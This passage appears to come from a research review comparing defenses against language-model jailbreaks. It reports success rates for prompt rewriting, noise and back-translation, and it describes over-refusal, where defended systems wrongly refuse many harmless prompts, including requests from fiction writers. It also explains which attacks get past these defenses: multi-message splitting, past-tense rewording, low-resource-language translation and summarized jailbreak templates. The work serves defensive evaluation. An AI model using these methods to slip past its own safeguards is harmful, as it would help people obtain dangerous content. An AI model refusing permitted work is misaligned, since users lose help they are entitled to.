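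If there was one copy of each kind, summaries and layout changes supplied only two of the seven votes, so the other five copies could have outvoted them even if both had stopped every jailbreak. The reported clustering counts against outvoting as the explanation, because a unanimous vote for compliance means the summary failed too. The vote counts for each kind of rewrite would show how often the summary failed.

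### What counts as semantic in the audit

Pratap and colleagues define a semantic jailbreak more narrowly than most of this literature. The prompt must be fluent, and removing any one short piece of text must not make it fail. The detective prompt might not qualify, since removing the role seemed to make it fail. Pratap and colleagues also group PAIR with GCG and AutoDAN as token-level attacks that produce statistically unusual text. That describes PAIR poorly, since its prompts are ordinary prose, but under this grouping Ji and colleagues' success against PAIR doesn't contradict the audit.

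The printed example shows why some of these prompts are hard to summarize into a plain request. It describes a group of stranded experts, assigns each a specialty, sets rules for how they will answer questions, and ends by asking the model only to confirm that it has understood. The harmful purpose is clear, but the prompt contains no single request that a summary could expose. A defense might have to wait for the user's next message and rewrite the whole conversation.

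Attacks over several messages make this problem worse. In a separate test, Pratap and colleagues split harmful goals over four messages, each of which looked harmless. A monitor read the conversation after every message, but 42.1% of 6,000 conversations ended in a jailbreak. DeepSeek had refused all 100 single prompts, yet 75.7% of its conversations ended in a jailbreak. They didn't test rewriting against this attack. Rewriting each message separately would probably do little, because the harmful goal appears only when the messages are read together.

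### PandaGuard's results by attack

PandaGuard, the large comparison that ranked paraphrasing among the strongest defenses, seems to contradict the audit. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found an average attack success rate of 12% without a defense, 9% with SmoothLLM, 5% with semantic smoothing and 4% with paraphrasing. But the averages combine very different results for different attacks, all of them averaged over 49 models:

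| Attack | No defense | SmoothLLM | Semantic smoothing | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 8% | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| TAP | 9% | 9% | 9% | 6% |
| DeepInception | 8% | 8% | 7% | 6% |
| Past tense | 20% | 13% | 16% | 15% |
| AutoDAN | 17% | 15% | 10% | 8% |
| AIM | 23% | 19% | 4% | 4% |
| BETTER_DAN | 15% | 13% | 1% | 0% |
| PromptRS | 35% | 25% | 5% | 5% |

TAP extends PAIR by exploring several lines of revision at once, and DeepInception builds nested stories in which fictional characters work toward the harmful goal. Rewriting has little or no advantage over noise against PAIR, TAP or DeepInception. Both kinds of rewriting do slightly worse than noise against an attack that only puts the request in the past tense.

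The large gains from rewriting are against fixed templates such as AIM and BETTER_DAN, and against PromptRS, which builds on a template. Over the five handwritten templates in the study, the average attack success rate is about 16% without a defense, 13% with character noise, 3% with semantic smoothing and 2% with paraphrasing. These templates are readable and work through their meaning, so rewriting can stop some semantic jailbreaks better than noise does.

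Noise may do badly because the templates are long and often repeat their instructions, so the model can still follow them when some words are damaged. It is less clear why paraphrasing does so well. Llama-3.1-8B, the safety-trained model that wrote the paraphrases, may have shortened the templates, left out their more extreme instructions, or refused to paraphrase them. A refusal would make the paraphraser a second safety check and would be little evidence of whether rewording breaks a jailbreak. Shen and colleagues don't report how often each happened.

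Semantic smoothing in this study also mixed different rewrites. PandaGuard's *Source code for panda_guard.role.defenses.semantic_smoothllm* handles summaries, paraphrases, translations and layout changes, among others, and counts votes by looking for stock refusal phrases. Shen and colleagues don't mention a trained network that chooses among the rewrites. On average, a single paraphrase did at least as well as this vote, so again there is no evidence that voting helps.

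The published comparison has no result for back-translation, although PandaGuard's *panda_guard.role.defenses package* documentation lists it as part of the software.

An average over attacks also makes a defense look safer than it is, because an attacker can choose the attack that works best for each request. *Blind, Not Weak* tested a vote over summaries against eleven ways to encode a request in text or images. With five summaries, the average encoding succeeded on 23.5% of requests, but at least one of the eleven succeeded on 81%. Without a defense, at least one succeeded on 89%, so even the most promising single rewrite gave little protection against this attacker. Many of these prompts weren't in ordinary language, so the result is only indirect evidence about fictional frames and persuasion.

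### A paraphrase baseline from 2026

Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, included a single paraphrase by Mistral-7B among their baselines. They ran 300 harmful prompts from HarmBench, a standard collection, on two small open models. These are some of the success rates:

| Model | No defense | Paraphrase | Escape characters | Safety reminder | Marking the prompt as data | Layered defense |
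|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.0% | 31.3% | 34.0% | 23.3% | 20.3% | 9.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.7% | 13.7% | 12.3% | 8.0% | 7.0% | 4.0% |

Paraphrasing made no clear difference on Qwen. The improvement on Llama is probably real (p ≈ 0.01), but it may have little to do with the new wording. Another defense did just as well on Llama without changing the request. It adds escape characters to simulate deleting the prompt, then repeats the request.

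The experiment has no character-noise baseline, and its HarmBench prompts seem to be mostly direct requests rather than requests wrapped in jailbreaks. The result is therefore better evidence of how models respond to paraphrased harmful requests than of whether paraphrasing can remove a jailbreak's framing.

The layered defense marks the user's message as data, adds a safety reminder, and has the model check its own answer, but it doesn't rewrite the request. An earlier version paraphrased only the prompts that a classifier flagged as risky. The classifier labeled 116 of the 300 harmful prompts safe, and these accounted for 73% of the successful attacks on that version. Bayoumi and colleagues then dropped both the classifier and the paraphrasing.

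They also tested four of the setups, but not paraphrasing, against an attacker model with up to ten tries per request. On Qwen, the success rate rose from 34.0% to 74.3% without a defense and from 9.7% to 45.0% with the layered defense. Most of the increase came from having more tries. In a test of the layered defense with 100 requests, an attacker that couldn't see the model's replies succeeded on 41, compared with 48 for one that could.

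An attacker may not need to learn how a paraphraser works, because trying ten different stories gives ten chances to get one past it. Tests with fixed prompts can also miss large differences between defenses. On Llama, the safety reminder and the data marking did about equally well against fixed prompts, but the adaptive attack succeeded on 16.3% of requests with the reminder and 31.3% with the marking. A small difference between paraphrasing and noise in a transfer test could likewise grow or reverse under an adaptive attack.

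### Why the figures are not directly comparable

The four main studies differ in almost every part of the experiment:

| Study | Jailbreaks | Rewriter | Rewrites | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | Automated attacks on each model, plus handwritten prompts | Target model | Ten of one kind, a random mix or a learned choice | GPT-3.5 rating |
| Pratap and colleagues | The same 100 public prompts for every model | Local model, probably the target | Seven, no learned choice reported | Llama Guard 3 |
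| Shen and colleagues | 19 attacks, not adapted to the defense | Llama-3.1-8B | One paraphrase or a mixed vote | Model rating, only 10 of 10 counts |
| Bayoumi and colleagues | 300 HarmBench prompts | Mistral-7B | One paraphrase | HarmBench classifier |

How much a defense can help depends on how often the attack succeeds without it, and this differed between studies. PAIR succeeded on most requests to undefended Vicuna, so Ji and colleagues could measure large reductions. In the audit, four of the six models left nothing for a defense to improve. PAIR's average success rate in PandaGuard was already only 8%, which left little room for noise and rewriting to differ.

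PandaGuard's scoring probably favors rewriting the most, because it counts even a harmful answer rated 9 as a success for the defense. Llama Guard labels answers safe or unsafe, so it may count the same answer as a jailbreak. This could explain part of the difference between PandaGuard's results and the audit's, but probably not all of it, because SmoothLLM also alters the prompt and should benefit from the same rule.

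The disagreement over handwritten jailbreaks is the hardest to explain. Mixed rewrites nearly eliminated them in PandaGuard, roughly halved them on Vicuna in Ji and colleagues' tests, and had no measurable effect in the audit. PandaGuard used well-known templates and a separate safety-trained rewriter, while the audit used a broader set of prompts and probably had each model rewrite the prompts it received. A model that complies with a role-play prompt may also rewrite it faithfully. Running the audit's prompts through PandaGuard's rewriter and counting its refusals would show whether the rewriter or the choice of prompts explains the difference.

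## Rewrites that make a harmful answer more likely

A rewrite can also turn a prompt the model would have refused into one it answers. How reliably a model refuses a harmful request depends partly on the request's wording, tense and language, and a rewrite may put the request into a form that safety training covered poorly. The increases in harmful answers from Phi-4 and Granite after semantic smoothing were small enough to be due to chance, but other experiments have found much larger increases.

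### Summaries of well-known jailbreaks

*AutoJailbreak* (Lu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) tested SemanticSmooth's summarizing step on eight models, which answered the summary instead of the original prompt. The increases in harmful answers appeared with six handwritten jailbreaks, which tell the model to play a character without rules, announce a fake developer mode, or forbid it to refuse. The paper combined each jailbreak with 96 harmful requests, which should give 576 answers per model, and the reported percentages fit that total.

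A judge model first decided whether an answer contained harmful information. It then sorted the remaining answers into refusals and off-topic replies. These are the rates in percent, without and with summarizing:

| Model | Harmful | Off topic | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 24.5 → 51.0 | 8.9 → 31.4 | 66.6 → 17.6 |
| GPT-4 | 7.1 → 22.7 | 5.4 → 11.3 | 70.8 → 66.0 |
| Llama 2 | 3.5 → 6.6 | 7.1 → 18.8 | 89.4 → 74.6 |
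| Llama 3 | 4.3 → 39.9 | 1.9 → 4.7 | 93.8 → 55.4 |
| Qwen | 50.2 → 80.4 | 4.9 → 12.5 | 44.9 → 7.1 |
| Claude | 0.7 → 0.0 | 11.8 → 49.3 | 87.5 → 50.7 |
| Vicuna | 85.1 → 54.0 | 3.5 → 19.6 | 11.4 → 26.4 |
| Mistral | 87.5 → 50.5 | 4.9 → 16.3 | 7.6 → 33.2 |

The three rates should add up to 100%, but for undefended GPT-4 they add up to 83%. If the first two figures are right, GPT-4 refused 87.5% of the prompts.

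Lu and colleagues don't discuss the increases. They suggest that summarizing works because it removes irrelevant material and exposes the harmful request, which the model then refuses. If so, refusals should have become more common, especially on models with good safety training. But refusals fell on six of the eight models and rose only on Vicuna and Mistral, which had rarely refused before.

The explanation also fits poorly with the results where summarizing seemed to succeed. Lu and colleagues tested summarizing on five other jailbreaks, which hide the request in code or LaTeX or spread it over a conversation. On GPT-4, summarizing cut harmful answers from 50.7% to 1.0%, but also cut refusals from 36.1% to 15.9%. The other 83.1% of the answers were off topic. On seven of the eight models, at least three-quarters of the answers to summaries were off topic, probably because the summaries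 had lost the request.

A more likely explanation for the increases is that the newer models recognized the famous jailbreaks, which developers had good reason to train against. A summary removes most of the familiar text but may well keep the instruction to comply, because the summarizer is told not to omit anything critical. Suppose a model that doesn't recognize a jailbreak answers the full version 85% of the time and the summary 50% of the time. A model that recognizes and refuses 95% of the full versions but none of the summaries would go from about 4% harmful answers to 50%, while a model that recognizes neither would go from 85% to 50%. Llama 3 changed roughly as in the first case, and Vicuna roughly as in the second.

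Two other defenses in the same test, spelling correction and erasing random parts of the prompt, also increased harmful answers on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Qwen and both Llama models, but reduced them on Vicuna and Mistral. Random erasure damages a familiar text, though it can't do much to expose a request. The result for spelling correction is harder to explain, because correction should barely change a well-written prompt, yet the rate of harmful answers on Qwen rose from 50.2% to 83.3%. Perhaps the undefended models ran in a slightly different setup.

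There were also only six jailbreaks, so two or three of them could account for most of the increase on Llama 3. Summarizing helped against most of the other attacks that Lu and colleagues tried. For example, it reduced GCG's success rate on Llama 2 from 100% to zero.

### Questions about the past

A much simpler change, rewording a harmful request as a question about how people did such things in the past, can have a similar effect (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024, *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*). To use a harmless example, "How do I bake a lemon cake?" would become "How did people bake lemon cakes in the 1950s?"

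Andriushchenko and Flammarion had GPT-3.5 reword 100 harmful requests as questions about the past, up to 20 times each. On GPT-4o, the success rate was 1% for the direct requests, 57% with one rewording and 88% with 20. With 20 rewordings, it rose from 0% to 53% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 0% to 27% on Llama-3 8B. Questions about the future worked less well, at 61% on GPT-4o and only 5% on Claude. The researchers suggest that models treat historical questions as more innocent, or that the training data contained more harmful requests about the future than about the past.

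The headline figures, which come from a GPT-4 judge, are probably too high; with a second judge, the rate on GPT-4o was 65%. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several scoring methods with human labels on 330 difficult answers. Only 40% of the answers that the past-tense study's method flagged as successes were real ones. The comparison used a smaller judge model and excluded obvious refusals, so the original study's error rate may be different. But a question about history can easily get a historical answer that is of little use to an attacker. Even so, the rise from 1% to 65% under the second judge is very large.

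The weakness is fairly easy to train away. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on a mixture of ordinary conversations and refusals of past-tense requests, then tested it on requests that weren't in the mixture:

| Share of refusals in the mixture | Attack success, 20 tries | Borderline harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
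| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The model could evidently learn to refuse these questions once its training included them. The difficulty is teaching it to do so without making it refuse too many other questions.

One of SemanticSmooth's seven rewrites puts all verbs in the past tense, which looks like the same change. It is probably less risky, because it produces sentences like "Wrote a detailed review" rather than questions about history. *PAST2HARM* (2026) finds that the weakness still exists in models that handle images as well as text, but that changing only the verbs works far less well than asking a natural historical question.

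In the preprint by Ji and colleagues, the tense change lowered the success rate of every attack they tried. It was the least effective of the seven rewrites against GCG on Vicuna, where 22% of attacks still worked. They attribute this to GCG suffixes having few verbs to change. They tested only jailbreaks and harmless prompts, not plain harmful requests that the model normally refuses, so their results don't show whether the tense change on its own weakens refusals.

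### Languages with little safety training

Translating a request can also take it outside the model's safety training. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used Google Translate to translate 520 harmful requests, then gave them to GPT-4. People judged that the model engaged with about 1% of the requests in English, 53% in Zulu and 43% in Scots Gaelic. An attacker who could choose among four languages with little training data would have succeeded on 79% of the requests, compared with 11% for four widely used languages, including Italian and Mandarin.

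The model may still recognize harm in these languages without acting on it. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, studied three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten well-resourced languages but 43.9% in six languages with little data, such as Yoruba and Khmer. To look inside the models, Aziz and colleagues took the average internal activation for harmful prompts, μ_H, and for harmless ones, μ_N, in the well-resourced languages. The difference gives a direction v, and the position of a prompt x along it gives a harmfulness score:

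v = (μ_H − μ_N) / ‖μ_H − μ_N‖, s(x) = h(x) · v,

where h(x) is the activation for that prompt. Removing this direction from the activations eliminated most refusals, so it apparently helps the model decide whether to refuse.

In most of the low-resource languages, harmful prompts still scored clearly higher than harmless ones, but they scored lower than harmful prompts in English or French, and fewer reached the range where the model refuses. Suppose a model refuses above a score of 2, and harmful prompts average 3 in English and 1.5 in Yoruba, while harmless ones average 0 and −1. The scores separate harmful from harmless prompts in both languages, but the model will usually refuse harmful prompts only in English. Adding more of the direction to the activations restored many of the refusals.

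A paraphrase could lower the score in the same way without making the request less harmful, but Aziz and colleagues didn't test rewording within a language. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suspect that tense is a separate problem. They argue that models represent the same idea similarly in different languages, so refusals carry over fairly well between them, whereas the past and present tenses need different representations.

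By 2026, the safety gap between English and other languages was smaller and less predictable on some newer models. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* found that translation alone no longer got harmful prompts past the safeguards of the models it tested. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) found that GPT-5.1 was 14.6 percentage points less safe in Hausa than in English, but Claude 4.5 Opus was safer in Hausa (44.6%) than in English (37.1%). *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes non-English safeguards as slightly weaker than English ones, with protection against jailbreaks the weakest.

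*AfriGuard* (2026) still found low refusal rates for unsafe prompts in most of the ten African languages tested, and higher rates for the same prompts in English. Part of that gap may come from how refusals were measured, since a second evaluator that could read longer texts detected more refusals in the African languages.

### Choosing the language and form of a rewrite

A defender should translate prompts into a language in which the target model refuses reliably. Ji and colleagues chose French for SemanticSmooth because the models they used have plenty of French training data. In one case in their preprint, translation did slightly worse than no defense, with adaptive AutoDAN succeeding on 40% of requests to Llama 2 with translation and 36% without it. The difference is two requests out of 50, which is too small to be evidence that French weakened the model's refusals.

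In round-trip translation, the model reads only the final version, which is normally in English, so its safety training in the intermediate languages doesn't matter. Those languages affect the result only through what the translator loses or changes. English is usually a sensible choice for the final version, but not always the safest. In *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026), attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 18.1% of the time in English and 11.2% in Mexican Spanish, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was equally vulnerable in both.

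The rewrite should also be a direct request in the present tense that names the harmful act in ordinary words. Past-tense questions failed more often as jailbreaks for harassment and sexual content, probably because those requests contain telltale words, according to Andriushchenko and Flammarion. A rewriter that replaces such words with polite synonyms could make a model more likely to accept the request. In back-translation, the reconstruction model should likewise produce "How do I make this?" rather than "How did people make this?", even if the answer is written as history.

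Before putting a defense into use, the defender could find many of these problems by rewriting plain harmful requests that the target model refuses and counting how many it then answers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found the weakness in Llama-3.1-8B with a test like this. A defender who can fine-tune the model could then add these rewrites to its refusal training, though the model might also refuse more harmless requests as a result.

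### Keeping the original prompt in the decision

If the rewrite replaces the prompt, the defense loses any refusal that the original would have triggered. Voting over altered copies doesn't prevent this, and it can make a harmful answer more likely when most copies get one, as about 80% of the summaries did on Qwen.

Using the rewrite only as a check avoids this problem, because withholding answers can't raise the attack success rate. For the six handwritten jailbreaks on Llama 3, that rate would be at most about 4%, compared with 40% when the summary replaced the prompt.

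On a weak model, however, checking whether the model refuses a summary of the prompt may protect less than replacing the prompt with that summary. Vicuna refused only 26% of the summaries, so up to 74% of the original prompts could still get a harmful answer. Replacing the prompt lowered the rate to 54%, partly because many answers to the summaries were off topic.

A separate filter on the original prompt can help, but its decisions may also depend on wording. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested OpenAI's o1 models, input filters blocked 78% of direct requests but only 27% of past-tense ones. A system that filters both the original prompt and a plainly worded rewrite would have two chances to catch a harmful request.

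Lu and colleagues' own defense first has a model decide whether the original prompt is a jailbreak. If so, the system rewrites the prompt in two ways, filters the answers for harmful content and picks the better one. With the six handwritten jailbreaks, the defense kept harmful answers below 1% on all eight models. Lu and colleagues didn't test it with individual parts removed, so it isn't clear how much the rewriting contributed.

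### When the rewriter refuses

A safety-trained rewriter sometimes refuses to rewrite a harmful prompt, as GPT-3.5 did in Jain and colleagues' paraphrasing test. The system should then refuse the user's request. If it falls back on the original prompt instead, the jailbreak reaches the target model unchanged. If it passes on the refusal as the rewrite, the target model will probably give a confused but harmless reply.

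A defender can't count on such refusals, however. In the past-tense study, GPT-3.5 complied with none of the 100 direct requests, according to the main judge, but it also reworded them for the attack. It must have reworded nearly all of them, because at least one rewording succeeded against the weakest target model for 98 of the 100 requests. Models seem to treat rewriting a harmful request as a different task from answering it. Some are stricter, and Llama 2, Llama 3 and Claude declined when Lu and colleagues asked them to write jailbreak prompts. But even these models might fix the spelling of a prompt or summarize it, because those tasks look much more innocent than writing an attack.

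## What the defenses cost users with harmless requests

Most chatbot users send harmless requests. A defense can make the answers worse, refuse the requests by mistake or keep users waiting. Which of these happens depends largely on whether the system answers the rewrite or uses it only as a check.

Suppose answers to the original prompts have an average quality of q, answers to the rewrites have q′, and a refusal is worth r. If the defense wrongly refuses a share f of harmless prompts, and these are otherwise typical, the average losses are:

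- Replacing: (1 − f)(q − q′) + f(q − r)
- Checking: f(q − r)

The first term in the top line applies to every prompt the system answers, however innocent it looks. A check has no such term.

### A poem with an exact last line

Ji and colleagues print an example of what rewriting does to a harmless prompt with strict formatting demands. The user wants a poem about missing classes, in four parts labeled "SECTION", that ends with the exact line "Can I get my money back for the classes I missed?" Vicuna-13B managed this without a defense. These are the results when it answered an altered prompt:

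| Change to the prompt | Section labels | Exact last line |
|---|---|---|
| Swap noise | garbled | lost |
| Single paraphrase by GPT-3.5 | kept | lost |
| Paraphrase by Vicuna | kept | kept |
| Synonyms | kept | reworded |
| Summary | lost | kept |
| Layout | lost | kept |
| Spelling, tense or French | kept | kept |

GPT-3.5 paraphrased the last line as a question about receiving a refund, which is a good paraphrase but useless to someone who wants the original wording. Vicuna's poem then ended with neither the original line nor the paraphrase. The summary kept the request for four sections but omitted the labels, so the poem had none.

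SemanticSmooth's vote doesn't help here, because it counts refusals and doesn't measure whether an answer does what the user asked. All seven kinds of rewrite got a poem, so the system would return one of the poems at random. If all seven kinds were equally likely and always gave these results, the user would get both the labels and the line 4/7 of the time (57%), regardless of the number of copies.

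With back-translation, Vicuna would write the poem from the original prompt, and the reconstruction model might then infer the prompt "Write a poem about missing classes" from that poem. The inferred prompt omits both formatting instructions, but the system would use Vicuna's response to it only to check for a refusal. Since Vicuna wouldn't refuse, the user would get the first poem with its labels and last line intact.

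### Losses when the model answers a rewrite

Ji and colleagues measured the same kind of damage on four benchmarks. AlpacaEval gives the share of answers that GPT-4 prefers to those of an older model. The formatting test counts answers that meet demands like those in the poem prompt, and the other two consist of multiple-choice questions. The scores for Vicuna-13B, in percent, are:

| Defense | AlpacaEval | Formatting | OpenBookQA | PIQA |
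|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9 | 46.8 | 76.4 | 68.4 |
| Swap noise | 58.7 | 18.7 | 54.2 | 25.6 |
| Single paraphrase by GPT-3.5 | 72.2 | 29.8 | 55.2 | 34.8 |
| Spelling | 81.9 | 42.9 | 74.6 | 66.8 |
| Paraphrase | 76.0 | 40.7 | 70.2 | 49.6 |
| Translation | 65.7 | 30.1 | 67.4 | 54.8 |
| Layout | 60.1 | 35.8 | 64.4 | 52.4 |
| Summary | 63.1 | 29.1 | 65.6 | 58.4 |
| Random choice | 68.2 | 30.7 | 71.4 | 56.9 |
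| Learned choice | 84.4 | 44.2 | 74.8 | 67.4 |

Summaries and layout changes protected best against PAIR but had the two lowest AlpacaEval scores of the seven rewrites. Summaries still beat swap noise on all four tests, so on Vicuna they were both safer than swap noise and better for users with harmless requests.

PIQA questions have two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. The model scores well below that with swap noise or the single paraphrase, so many replies must have chosen neither option, perhaps because the altered prompt no longer included the options or the model refused.

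With the learned choice of rewrites, Vicuna's AlpacaEval score fell by only 2.5 points, or about five prompts out of 200, which could be chance. The score fell more on the other two models, from 94.8 to 87.3 on GPT-3.5 and from 90.4 to 81.9 on Llama 2. The formatting score for the learned choice may be too high, because the network's harmless training prompts came from the same collection as the test prompts, and Ji and colleagues report testing on all 541 prompts in it.

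The measured loss from a single paraphrase varies between studies. Jain and colleagues found a 10–15% loss, also on AlpacaEval, but suspect that part of it arose because GPT-3.5 sometimes answered the instruction instead of paraphrasing it. Vicuna then received this answer as its prompt and thanked the user for the information. Wang and colleagues found that paraphrasing lowered Vicuna's score only from 6.80 to 6.69 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions whose answers GPT-4 rates from 1 to 10.

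Round-trip translation did more damage on arithmetic, where every detail matters. In the test by Yung and colleagues, it raised GPT-4's error rate from 13% to 29%, though they describe this as a "promising low impact". They note that other tasks might give different results. Translation would probably harm a request for a birthday poem less than an arithmetic problem.

A benchmark can also understate the damage if the undefended model already scores near chance on it. Robey and colleagues ran SmoothLLM on Vicuna with ten copies and 5% swap noise. The PIQA score fell from 77.4% to 66.1%, while the score on ToxiGen, a test of recognizing toxic text, fell only from 52.9% to 48.7%. ToxiGen questions have two possible answers, so the undefended model was already close to guessing and its score had little room to fall. Robey and colleagues nevertheless take the small drop as a sign that the defense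 does little harm.

### What back-translation loses

Back-translation lowered GPT-3.5's MT-Bench score from 8.71 to 8.60, Llama 2's from 7.36 to 7.26, and Vicuna's from 6.80 to 6.34. Vicuna's score fell further, to 6.11, without the likelihood filter. This filter releases the model's original answer when the reconstructed prompt doesn't fit that answer.

Since back-translation leaves released answers unchanged, false refusals should account for the whole loss, apart from random variation. If a refusal gets a rating of 1, the formula for checking gives

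f = (6.80 − 6.34) / (6.80 − 1) ≈ 0.08.

So the system would have refused about six of the 80 harmless questions (8%) on Vicuna. Without the filter, the same calculation gives 12%. For GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 it gives 1% or 2%, about one question each. These are rough estimates, because GPT-4's ratings vary and the refused questions may not be typical.

The filter can't prevent every false refusal. The defense's list of refusal phrases includes "illegal", so a correct answer to "Can my landlord enter without notice?" that contains that word could trigger the refusal message before the system reconstructs a prompt. Better refusal detection would avoid this.

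A single paraphrase lowered the average score less than back-translation did on Vicuna (6.69 compared with 6.34), but more on GPT-3.5 (8.43 compared with 8.60). These averages don't show how the harm is spread across users. Paraphrasing can make many answers slightly worse, while back-translation leaves most users unaffected but causes the model to refuse a few of them. A refusal is easy to notice, but a user who gets the wrong sum because a translator changed the problem may never find out.

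### False refusals on newer models

Benchmarks like AlpacaEval contain few requests that sound dangerous. XSTest was designed for this purpose: it mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that resemble them, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Mia and colleagues used it in 2026 to test several defenses on Llama-3.1-8B:

| Defense | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered |
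|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0% | 2.5% |
| SmoothLLM | 10.0% | 8.0% |
| PARDEN | 17.6% | 2.5% |
| Paraphrase | 33.2% | 6.5% |
| Erase-and-check | 46.8% | 0.0% |

Paraphrasing quadrupled the false refusals and may also have made the model slightly more likely to answer plain harmful requests. But in the same study, nine jailbreak attacks had an average success rate of only 0.7% with paraphrasing, compared with 20% with SmoothLLM. If the rewriter itself refused many of the prompts, that would explain both the strong protection and the false refusals, but not the possible increase in harmful answers.

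Zhang, Chen and colleagues found nearly the opposite with the same target model. When models paraphrased their own prompts, they rarely refused harmless requests but accepted more of the harmful ones. Systems called "paraphrase defenses" evidently behave very differently, so a defender has to test the particular rewriter.

The results for SmoothLLM also conflict. Li and colleagues found that it rejected about 4% of ordinary benchmark questions on GPT-4, but Yin and colleagues list it among the defenses with a high rate of false refusals on Qwen2.5-72B.

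Zhang, Chen and colleagues also tested 1,000 ordinary user requests and found fewer false refusals than on XSTest, so the rates in the table overstate how often the defenses refuse harmless requests in everyday use. But when attacks are rare, even a low rate can produce more false refusals than there are attacks. If one request in a thousand is a jailbreak attempt, a defense that wrongly refuses an extra 1% of harmless requests refuses about ten of them for every jailbreak attempt.

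Fiction writers are likely to have harmless requests refused more often than other users. Ji and colleagues' prompt about the detective and the poisoning, for example, could have come from a mystery writer. Their experiment counts a refusal of that prompt as a success, but it would be a false refusal if a mystery writer had sent it. Using the summary only as a check wouldn't help, because the system would refuse the prompt either way. None of the benchmarks above measures how often writers would get such refusals.

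### Waiting for an answer

Ji and colleagues timed their defenses on Vicuna-13B with 50 GCG prompts and answers of at most 200 tokens. Each voting defense used ten copies. These are the average times in seconds:

| Defense | One GPU | Four GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| Single paraphrase | 1.74 | 0.32 |
| Swap noise | 7.76 | 0.62 |
| Summary | 43.82 | 2.27 |
| Learned choice | 51.38 | 3.41 |

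Random noise takes almost no time to generate, while SemanticSmooth needs a language model to write every copy of the prompt. On one GPU, SemanticSmooth with a learned choice of transformations took about seven times as long as swap noise and 72 times as long as no defense.

It ran 15 times faster with four GPUs than with one. Dividing the work among four GPUs would make it at most about four times faster, so the faster version must also have used them more efficiently, perhaps by processing several copies at once. When copies are processed together, extra ones can add little time. In Robey and colleagues' timings with swap noise on Vicuna, two copies took 3.66 seconds and ten took 4.21. The user hardly notices the difference, but the operator still has to pay for the extra computation.

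Wang and colleagues timed back-translation on the same size of Vicuna, with answers of up to 300 tokens. On MT-Bench questions, the averages were:

| Defense | Seconds |
|---|---|
| None | 41.56 |
| Paraphrase | 45.42 |
| Back-translation, stopping early | 49.86 |
| Back-translation | 86.91 |
| SmoothLLM | 128.12 |

Back-translation roughly doubles the response time because the model writes two full answers. Stopping the second answer after 20 tokens cut the extra time from 109% to 20%. The defense success rate against GCG fell from 98% to 96%, a difference of one prompt.

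These times can't be compared with those of Ji and colleagues. Both groups used the same type of GPU, yet an undefended answer to a GCG prompt took 53.84 seconds in one study and 0.71 in the other. The different limits on answer length could explain at most a factor of 1.5 in this 76-fold difference, so the software must have run very differently. The times of 51 seconds for SemanticSmooth and 87 for back-translation therefore don't show that SemanticSmooth is faster.

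Ratios within a study are more informative, but they also depend on the setup. SmoothLLM took three times as long as no defense in Wang and colleagues' test and eleven times as long in Ji and colleagues'. These ratios roughly match the number of copies of each prompt that the tests used, three and ten. Ji and colleagues also timed only attack prompts, which often end in short refusals under a good defense, so their figures don't show how long a user with a harmless request would wait for a full answer.

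Average times also don't show how long a user waits for the first word, which matters in a chat. An undefended model can display its answer as it writes. Back-translation has to check the complete answer first, so the user would see nothing for most of the 50 seconds. A paraphrase defense has to delay only the start of the answer, which can then be displayed as the model writes it.

### Voting without replacing the prompt

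Robey and colleagues' variant of SmoothLLM, which can return the answer to the original prompt, avoids most of the loss of quality. With ten copies of the prompt, it matched the undefended model on the formatting test at every noise level they tried and protected about as well against PAIR and GCG as before.

Both results are consistent with the variant releasing the original answer only when the model complies with every noisy copy. The rule as printed would have reduced either quality or protection, depending on whether the judge flags every compliant answer or only harmful ones.

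This strict rule causes more wrong refusals of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. If the model has a 2% chance of refusing each noisy copy of such a prompt, independently of the others, it will refuse at least one of ten copies 18% of the time, and one refusal is enough to block the prompt. A majority vote would almost never block it.

SemanticSmooth could work the same way. It would still vote over the rewrites, but if most of them got an answer, it would return the answer to the original prompt. DR-Smoothing is designed to do this after its noise step.

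Using the learned choice only as a check would help little on Vicuna, because it already changes harmless prompts very little. A vote over ten summaries could benefit much more. It protected Vicuna almost as well as the learned choice against adaptive PAIR, and using it as a check might avoid most of its 24-point loss on AlpacaEval without a trained network. The remaining loss would depend on how often the model refuses summaries of harmless prompts, which Ji and colleagues don't report. Protection might fall somewhat, because a jailbreak that passed the vote would get a full answer to the original prompt instead of a possibly garbled one.

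A check would also save computation, because the answers to the rewrites could stop after a few words, as in back-translation. Suppose each summary has 100 tokens and each full answer has 300. If the model writes ten summaries and a full answer to each, it writes 4,000 tokens. If each of those answers stops after 20 tokens and the model also writes one full answer to the original prompt, the total is 1,500.

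### Long prompts, code and conversations

Most of the published measurements use short, self-contained prompts, although many people now give models whole documents, programs and long conversations. MT-Bench includes some coding questions, but Wang and colleagues report only the average score across all 80 questions.

Replacing a prompt with a rewritten version is likely to do more harm when the prompt is long. Jain and colleagues limit each paraphrase to 100 tokens, or roughly 75 words, which is enough for an AlpacaEval instruction but not for a contract that the user wants checked. They also expect larger losses when a prompt contains worked examples for the model to imitate, since a paraphraser may change the pattern. Without a length limit, ten paraphrases of a 5,000-token document would require generating 50,000 tokens before the model answered. Back-translation would still need only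 one short reconstructed prompt, because the length of that prompt doesn't depend on the length of the document.

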